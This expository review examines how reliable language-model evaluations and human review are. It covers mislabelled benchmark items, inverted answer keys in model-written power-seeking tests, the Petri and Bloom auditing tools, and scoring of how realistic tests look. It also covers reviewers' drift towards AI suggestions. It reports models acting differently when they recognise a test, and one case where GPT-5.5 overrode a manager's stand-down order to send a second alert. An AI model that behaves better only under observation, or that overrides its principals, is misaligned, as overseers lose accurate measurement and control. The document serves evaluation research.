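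To find out how often this happened, the researchers read a random 120 of the 703 pairs that some judges had gotten right and others wrong. Seventeen had a wrong or ambiguous label, and these were concentrated among the hardest pairs. In a second test, the researchers trained a small model to judge conversations, using equal numbers of pairs from different levels of difficulty. The model was less than half as accurate when trained on the hardest fifth as when trained on the easiest three-fifths. Wrong labels could explain this, but so could the difficulty itself, since a small model may learn little from pairs that much larger models judge incorrectly.

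Tang and colleagues removed the 17 faulty pairs and then the hardest 5% of the rest, which left 652. Some faulty pairs probably remained. If the rate of 17 in 120 is typical, the 583 pairs that nobody read contained about 83 more. The cut removed only 34 pairs, so at least 49 or so faulty pairs would remain, about 7.5% of the published set. The effect on the ranking of judges seems small, since putting the hardest 5% back left the order almost unchanged (a rank correlation of at least 0.997).

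Deleting the hardest pairs also discards some correctly labelled ones, which are the most useful for comparing strong judges. Having people read the 34 pairs would have preserved those, and would have taken about a quarter of the effort the researchers had already spent on their random sample of 120.

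## A released dataset of model-written AI evaluations

Developers use language models to write test questions for other language models. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* and released the questions. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) credits them with the first systematic account of sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Other researchers later re-examined part of the dataset and found faults the original filters had missed.

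### From a trait to a ranked list of statements

The project produced 133 datasets on traits that models claim to have, such as political views or a wish for power. For each trait, a language model wrote statements that someone with the trait would agree with and others that they would reject. A tester then asks another model whether it would say each statement. If the trait is a wish for power, the intended label is "yes" for "I want more control over what people do" and "no" for "I am content to let others decide". The model's score is the share of its answers that match these labels. If a set has equal numbers of both labels, a model that agrees with everything scores 50%, so a tendency to agree does not look like a wish for power.

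To check the labels, Perez and colleagues used a preference model, which learns from people's choices between replies and gives each reply a score. The usual way to turn its scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability is

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(score for "no" − score for "yes"))

If "yes" scores 2 points more than "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.88, and a 5-point lead gives 0.99. Perez and colleagues ranked the statements by the probability of the intended label and kept up to 500 per label. This ranking probably favours blunt statements, because they leave the least doubt about the label. "I want as much power as possible" would rank above "I'd rather keep running this project myself", although the second is closer to how a wish for power might appear in ordinary work.

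People then rated statements from the 133 datasets. Relevance to the trait averaged 4.4 out of 5, 95.5% of the labels were correct, and 94.5% of the statements were unambiguous. Wrong labels at this rate change the scores only slightly. A model that always showed the trait would score 95.5% instead of 100%, and one that never did would score 4.5% instead of 0%.

Like other audits of texts that a filter has kept, these ratings don't show how many good statements the preference model rejected. With so few wrong labels, the ratings are also a weak test of whether the model's confidence predicts quality. A better test would include statements from the bottom of the ranking.

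### Winogenerated and the cost of several filters

Another part of the release, Winogenerated, tests for gender bias. It is a larger, model-written version of Winogender, a set of hand-written sentences like "The plumber told the customer that ___ would be back on Monday" (an invented example). The tester compares the probabilities a model assigns to "he", "she" and "they" for different occupations.

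A usable sentence has to name the occupation, include a second person and leave a gap for a pronoun that clearly refers to the worker. Each extra condition reduces the share of usable drafts. If drafts independently met each of four conditions 80% of the time, only 41% would meet all four. Perez and colleagues generated these sentences in several stages and used language models to filter the results along the way.

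They also reported a loss of diversity. A filter can cause this even if every sentence it keeps is good. Suppose half the draft sentences follow one familiar pattern, and a filter passes 80% of those but only 20% of the others. The familiar pattern then makes up 80% of what remains. People who rate the sentences one at a time would not notice this change, so an audit also needs to compare the collection before and after filtering.

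### What the 2024 re-examination found

In 2024, researchers in the MATS programme, which trains people in AI safety research, re-examined a different part of the release, about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories related to the risks of advanced AI, such as a desire for power, wealth or survival. People had written about a third of the questions and a language model the rest. For each model-written question, a separate step determined which answer matched the trait. The 95.5% figure for correct labels does not cover these questions.

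Some model-written questions gave away the answer with "(PICK THIS)" or "(CORRECT)" after one of the choices. Other records contained stray codes, had no question or combined several questions. Some questions appeared more than ten times. Simple rules could catch many of these faults. The most serious fault was that the whole answer key was inverted in the power and wealth categories, which is harder to spot because the questions look normal. Under that key, a model that always turned down power would get the highest possible score for wanting it. The researchers called the hints rare but did not count the other faults.

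They also gave the same models both the human-written and the model-written questions. If both sets measured a trait equally well, a model should score about the same on each. The average gap was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest gap was for power-seeking, where Haiku scored 25% on the human-written questions and 88% on the model-written ones.

The gaps were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. The researchers tested this by asking the same questions four times, which shows that the models' answers were stable but not that new questions would produce the same gaps.

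### Why the two sets disagreed

The inverted answer key could explain much of the most striking result. The researchers list this fault among the problems with the model-written questions but do not say whether they corrected it before comparing the scores. If they did not, Haiku's true score on the model-written power questions would be 12%, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13 and reverse direction. But correcting that category would lower Haiku's average gap only from 23 points to about 20, so there must be other causes.

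One is the age of the model that wrote the questions, an unreleased version of Claude from 2022. When the MATS researchers generated new questions with a more recent model, the average gap fell to 2 to 3 points, but only after they told the model to write about topics common in the human-written set. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of a better model from that of more similar topics.

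The two sets also differed in format. Every human-written question ended with "Answer:" and none of the model-written ones did, and even small changes like this can affect a model's answer. A simple classifier using sentence embeddings could tell the two sets apart 99% of the time, which fell to 70% after the researchers regenerated the questions. They took the separation as a sign of different content, but the classifier may have relied partly on format.

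The human-written questions were not necessarily better. The researchers had an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, grade every question from 1 to 10. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, compared with 7.2 for the human-written ones and 7.5 for the examples that Perez and colleagues had written to show the model what to do. On the judge's scale, a question with wrong labels gets 3, a sound question that asks directly about a preference gets 7, and one that describes a realistic situation in which the choice reveals the preference gets 8 or more.

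The judge's scores also need checking, since the researchers spot-checked them but published no measure of agreement with people. If the 16 categories were equal in size, and every question in the two with inverted keys correctly scored 3, the other 14 categories would have to average about 8.8 for the overall average to be 8.1. That seems too high for questions with so many faults. Unless the researchers had already corrected the keys, the judge probably missed many of the wrong labels.

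Still, other evidence counts against treating human writing as the standard. *BenchMarker* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests for language models, found fewer writing flaws in questions from educators' exams than in those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically. This suggests that it matters who the human writers are, not only that they are human. Fluency filters would probably not have repaired the crowdworkers' questions or the generated ones, because measures such as perplexity and grammar can give higher ratings to questions with obvious flaws, according to *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (2024).

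### Why a correct label is not enough

A label is correct if the marked answer expresses the trait, while a question is a valid measure if a model's answer depends on whether the model has the trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses the term "construct" for the attribute a score is meant to measure, and asks whether the construct exists and whether it alone determines the responses.

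Nearly everyone would approve of labelling "yes" as the power-seeking answer to "Would you like more control over the company's decisions?" But a model might answer "no" because it does not want control, because it learned in training to deny such wishes, or because it tends to pick whichever option comes first. The label is correct in all three cases, but the answer reflects the trait only in the first. A rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) therefore covers whether researchers have addressed other explanations, such as memorization or following instructions.

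Questions about a model's own traits are especially doubtful because they assume that its answers match its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this assumption with nine evaluations and models from six companies and laboratories. They measured, for example, how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in different school and university subjects, and asked it to predict those rates. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, compared with 0.16 when the questions were about "capable AI agents in general". Models also gave estimates of harmful behaviour that were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

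Unlike the test Perez and colleagues used, this one asked for rates instead of yes-or-no answers, and it measured whether a model could identify the situations in which it would behave worse, not whether the most power-seeking models report that trait. The result is still a reason to test a model's behaviour separately from the traits it reports. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that even a model's outputs are not enough to judge its safety, which depends on the consequences of those outputs.

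The MATS researchers proposed a partial check called limit testing. They tell a model to answer in the most power-seeking way it can, and then in the least power-seeking way. If its answer to a question stays the same, the question cannot detect differences in power-seeking. Many questions about self-awareness failed the equivalent test because their wrong answers sounded human, such as "I love eating spicy food!", and models would not choose them even when told to. Such a question can be correctly labeled and still be useless. Passing shows only that a question can detect a trait when a model has been told to display it.

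### Newer tools and their agreement with people

More recent tools test how a model behaves in simulated situations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes a description of a behaviour and invents scenarios in which it might occur. One language model simulates the user and the surroundings, and another scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

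Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests a wider range of behaviour. An "auditor" model receives a short written instruction for a test and improvises the scenario, and a judge scores the resulting transcript. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops it.

The developers of Bloom compared its judges with their own ratings of 40 transcripts. For Petri, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, compared judges with one person's ratings of 65 transcripts. They rated how clearly the tested model had shown that it knew it was in a test. The table gives the rank correlation between each judge and the human ratings:

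| Tool | Judge | Transcripts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | Claude Opus 4.1 | 40 | 0.86 |
| Bloom | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Petri | Claude Opus 5, scoring one quality at a time | 65 | 0.82 |
| Petri | Claude Opus 5, scoring all qualities at once | 65 | 0.76 |
| Petri | GPT-5.4, scoring all qualities at once | 65 | 0.16 |

Agreement within one tool can therefore range from good to almost none, depending on the judge. Asking a judge about one quality at a time also helped. The standard Petri judge scores about 40 qualities at once, which may leave it less attention for each.

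The best figures are probably somewhat too high. Gupta and colleagues chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which raises the correlation. They had also refined the instructions by studying the two Claude judges' mistakes. With 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value between about 0.74 and 0.93. In the Petri comparison, the rater saw the judges' scores and reasons before rating the transcripts, which may have drawn the human ratings towards the judges'. The 65 transcripts also came only from the 72 (out of 352) in which at least one judge had found signs of awareness. Nobody read the other 280, so the comparison cannot show how often every judge missed such signs.

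Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom's scores rise when a behaviour is known to be present, which is closer to a test of validity. They secretly instructed models to show ten unusual traits, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for every trait except self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a trait that matches its description. But the researchers used the same description to instruct the models and to generate the scenarios, so the test does not show whether Bloom would detect a trait in another form.

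### Scoring how realistic a test looks

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so developers have begun to score generated tests for realism. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that checks each message from the auditor before the tested model sees it and triggers a new version if the message seems implausible. For Claude models, the filter and rewritten test instructions together lowered signs of test awareness by a median of 47%. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter sometimes flags too much or too little, and gives no figure for its agreement with people. In the current version of the tool, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the filter is off by default and requires a realism score of at least 0.6 when turned on.

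Another measure is the realism win rate. A judge sees a test transcript next to a real one and picks the more realistic, and the win rate is how often it picks the test. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% on one set of coding tests by giving the auditor real code and real system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives. However, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that more realistic individual prompts did not make whole Petri transcripts harder to distinguish from real ones.

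The win rate also depends on how the judge sees the transcripts. In *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, Menon and Aranguri (2026) showed judges the same pairs in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the test transcript more often when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. When Sonnet 4.5 rated the transcripts one at a time, every test scored below every real transcript, which implies a win rate of 0%. When it compared them in pairs, with the order balanced, the win rate was 28 to 45%. The study used only ten test and ten real transcripts, but the two methods gave clearly different results. Kissane and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests, and that it was most suspicious of harmful or unusual ones.

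A more realistic test can also stop measuring what its designers intended. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor revise each message using criticism from a copy of the tested model. When that model was Sonnet 4.6, the win rate rose from 10% to 26%. But the revised tests followed their original instructions less closely. The drop was largest in the tests of GPT-5.5, where an LLM judge's score for following the instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Nobody has compared that score, or the study's win rates, with human ratings.

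In one test, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station and could alert the regulator. In the original version, it discovered falsified figures and a manager ordered it to stand down, but it later overrode the order and sent a second alert. In the more realistic version, emissions stayed within the legal limit, the plant manager was available and nobody told GPT-5.5 to stand down. It sent a single alert through the approved channel. This version never created the situation that had provoked the override, which may be why GPT-5.5 appears to behave better in it.

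## How fluent text and displayed scores affect reviewers

Human review can make up for the weaknesses of automatic scores only if people notice the errors that the scores miss. Experiments on reviewers show that they often don't. Fluent or confident writing can make errors of content harder to notice, and people who see a machine's assessment before giving their own tend to shift theirs towards it.

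### Fluent and confident text

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how a bad translation changes people's trust in the system that produced it. Their 89 participants each read five machine translations of news. After each one, they rated their trust in the system, read a human translation of the same passage and rated their trust again. The first, second, third and fifth translations were good and the same for everyone. The fourth was also good for 29 people, but it was clumsy with roughly the right meaning for 32 and fluent with the wrong meaning for 28.

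The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered after the next good translation. The fluent but wrong translation lowered it by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the control group. People's trust in the wrong translation itself did not fall even after they read the correct version (3.00 before, 3.11 after).

This was a pilot with one example of each kind of error, and nobody checked whether participants realized that the human translation contradicted what they had just read. The clumsy translation was also hard to understand, and half of the people who answered every other comprehension question correctly got the one about it wrong. Some of the drop in trust may therefore have come from not understanding the text.

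In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of chatbot answers by giving five models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously or authoritatively and persuasively. They compared the results with ordinary answers. Paid online crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, marked the answers for factual errors. The researchers marked a subset themselves as an expert standard.

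| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to experts | Most that crowdworkers can have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the experts', which assumes that every answer the crowdworkers marked contained an error. The crowdworkers missed most errors even in ordinary answers, and nearly all errors in assertive ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the expert rates probably come from only 50 to 60 answers per tone, and the experts knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to check.

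One fault can also affect how people judge another. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers that belonged to different questions. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the question.

Both experiments tested older systems, with translation systems from 2016 and chatbots from 2023 or earlier. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used more recent text, 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. They asked 475 people to research whether the sentences were accurate. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for an AI checker built for the task. The experiment did not vary the style of the sentences, so it can't show how much of the human error was due to fluency.

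### Showing translators a machine's marks

Reviewers often start from a machine's output rather than from scratch. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this with professional translators evaluating English–German translations. A GPT-4-based program highlighted possible errors, and the translators could delete, change or add highlights before scoring each short passage from 0 to 100. The table compares evaluation with and without the program's highlights.

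| | Without machine marks | With machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per passage | 58 | 52 |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two translators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Planted errors that translators marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged passages that scored below the intact version | 86% | 76% |

Translators spent about 10% less time per passage when the program had already marked errors. Zouhar and colleagues emphasize the larger drop in time per marked error, from 71 to 31 seconds, but time per passage is a better measure of the saving. The program supplied an average of 1.51 marks per passage, so much of the drop in time per error comes from counting marks the translators merely kept.

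The rise in agreement is also ambiguous, because two people who start from the same marks will tend to agree whether or not the marks are right. Comparing the scores with a separate set of professional annotations is more informative, and it showed a modest improvement. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the assisted scores and about 0.24 for two methods without machine marks.

The planted errors were nonsense words that the program did not highlight. Translators who saw the program's marks found more of these errors than those who did not, but they less often scored the damaged passage below the intact version. This may be because the intact version also had marks, which had already lowered its score.

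Zouhar and colleagues also propose skipping passages in which the program finds no errors. These made up 23.8% of the total, and translators added no marks to 88% of them. Giving them all a perfect score without human review changed the order of only one pair of translation systems and would save almost a quarter of the budget. This seems worthwhile for ranking systems but is riskier for certifying single texts, since translators found errors in the other 12%, or about 3% of all passages. The true figure could be higher, because people may search less carefully when the program has marked nothing.

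The choice of program also matters. Both the assisted evaluation and the GPT-4-based program on its own ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. That system may have been the best, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign of bias and suggest using two different language models to produce the marks.

A later experiment, *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), found similarly small time savings when professional translators edited marks from two automatic systems instead of starting from scratch. Editing took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. In almost every comparison, it also brought the results closer to human annotations that had gone through a second round of checking.

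These translators deleted between 25 and 29% of the machine's marks and added about twice as many new marks as the machine had made. A second look also helped translators with their own annotations, to which they added 30 to 41% as many marks as they had made the first time.

### Drift towards the suggestion

The results are less reassuring for tasks that leave more room for interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a list or already highlighted on the form.

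GPT-4's suggested labels did not save time. In the main comparison, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People felt more confident with the suggestions. The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when people couldn't see them, and 81 to 87% when they could. The number of excerpts labeled with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19 when people saw a list of suggestions.

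Since the themes are subjective, some of these changes may have been improvements. But the resulting labels are useless for testing the model that suggested them. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, yet its average F1 score was 0.47 against the independent human labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

Reviewers' drift toward the scores they see would also undermine methods that use a human sample to correct an automatic average. Suppose a label check accepts 90% of the texts in a random sample and independent reviewers accept 80%. The correction lowers the check's average by 10 points. If reviewers see the check's verdicts and adopt them in half of all cases where they would have disagreed, the gap shrinks to 5 points and the corrected estimate is 5 points too high. A larger sample would not help, because the additional reviewers would also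 see the check's verdicts.

Drift also occurs when there is a right answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about matters such as facts, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, or worked through smaller questions that Gemini had mostly filled in. The table gives the accuracy of majority verdicts from three people:

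| | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, help from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions, help from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on the questions the model got right. But they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to have people review its work. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the drop in corrections.

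Some errors are much harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowdworkers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count. Label errors in generated text often resemble these, since the sentence looks fine and only the label's definition reveals the error.

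People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. It also did not matter whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, so early mistakes did not make people noticeably more careful.

### Errors that survive a second human check

Teams often have a second person check the first person's work. For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), experts recorded how the datasets in 100 research papers had been made, including whether people or models had written the annotations. One expert filled in the details for each paper, and another reviewed and corrected them. The researchers then re-examined 100 of the experts' annotations with the help of GPT-4.1 mini's answers and found that 26% were still wrong. Many of the mistakes were human-written dataset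 annotations classified as model-generated.

The 26% error rate comes from only 100 annotations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 35%, even if the sample was random. If the researchers had concentrated on cases where the model disagreed with the experts, 26% would overstate the error rate. The model's answers may also have influenced the re-examination. The task was to find details in long papers, which is different from judging a short generated text. Even with short texts, the audits of unaltered reviews showed that a single reader can be wrong about one time in nine. The result is mainly a warning against treating "checked by two experts" as a guarantee. The second expert had seen the first one's answers, so the two judgments were not independent.

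### What changes in review design achieve

Asking reviewers about meaning before fluency might keep fluent writing from influencing how they judge content. The evidence for this is indirect. Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores from people who had first checked answers for specific errors with scores from people who had not. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every type of error, which the researchers attribute to priming. But the same people supplied both the error marks and the scores, and that alone would strengthen the relationship. A better test would randomly vary the order of the questions and compare reviewers' judgments with known errors.

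The evidence on hiding the machine's verdict is better. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups different parts of their AI checker's output, and analysed the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident. The checker was right about 60.5% of them. Without help, people were right 71.3% of the time when the checker was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Search results and quotations from web pages raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, although the second rise was not significant. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised the first figure to 86% but made people significantly worse when the checker was wrong, with no clear overall gain. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people, while a verdict alone had no significant effect.

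In a later round, people who had practised the task were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full display with verdicts and confidence reduced it. A team that tests its review screen on beginners may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

Hiding only the confidence score may not be enough. Shi and colleagues withheld Sonnet's confidence and shuffled its three candidate answers, yet people still corrected fewer of its mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

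*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes showing reviewers two conflicting model outputs, so that there is no single suggestion to accept. Jain and colleagues similarly presented arguments for opposite verdicts. People did no worse when the checker was wrong, but no better when it was right, and may have ignored the arguments. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) saw the model's label only after recording their own. This adds a step, but it gives the team an independent verdict for validating the model, even if the annotator later changes their label.

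Planting known errors can reveal which reviewers are affected by drift, though it does not prevent it. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to correct parts of translations. On average, translators kept 12.8% of these marks for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. The English–German average was high partly because one translator kept 78.8%, while the median was 13.5%. Ten planted marks would usually be enough to distinguish a translator who keeps 13.5% from one who keeps 78.8%. The first would keep five or more less than 1% of the time, and the second would keep fewer than five about 1% of the time.

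Planted items have to resemble the errors a team is worried about. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers missed 18% of wrong digits but 69% of errors that required understanding the rules, so planting only wrong digits would have made the reviewers look more reliable than they were. False marks test whether reviewers accept bad suggestions, while unmarked errors test whether they look beyond what the machine has highlighted.

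Asking reviewers to make corrections has mixed effects. In the control variates work described earlier, editing made human judgments more consistent, but it takes effort, which people may avoid by reporting fewer errors. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, and was slightly more accurate overall (68% versus 66%). This difference in accuracy disappeared in a model that controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Requiring corrections may suit a dataset in which most labels are right and false corrections are the main danger, but it is a poor choice for finding as many errors as possible.

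When reviewers approve or reject an LLM judge's label, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. The review tool in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows the judge's label but makes reviewers select one themselves. This takes about the same effort whether or not they agree with the judge, although they still see its answer first.
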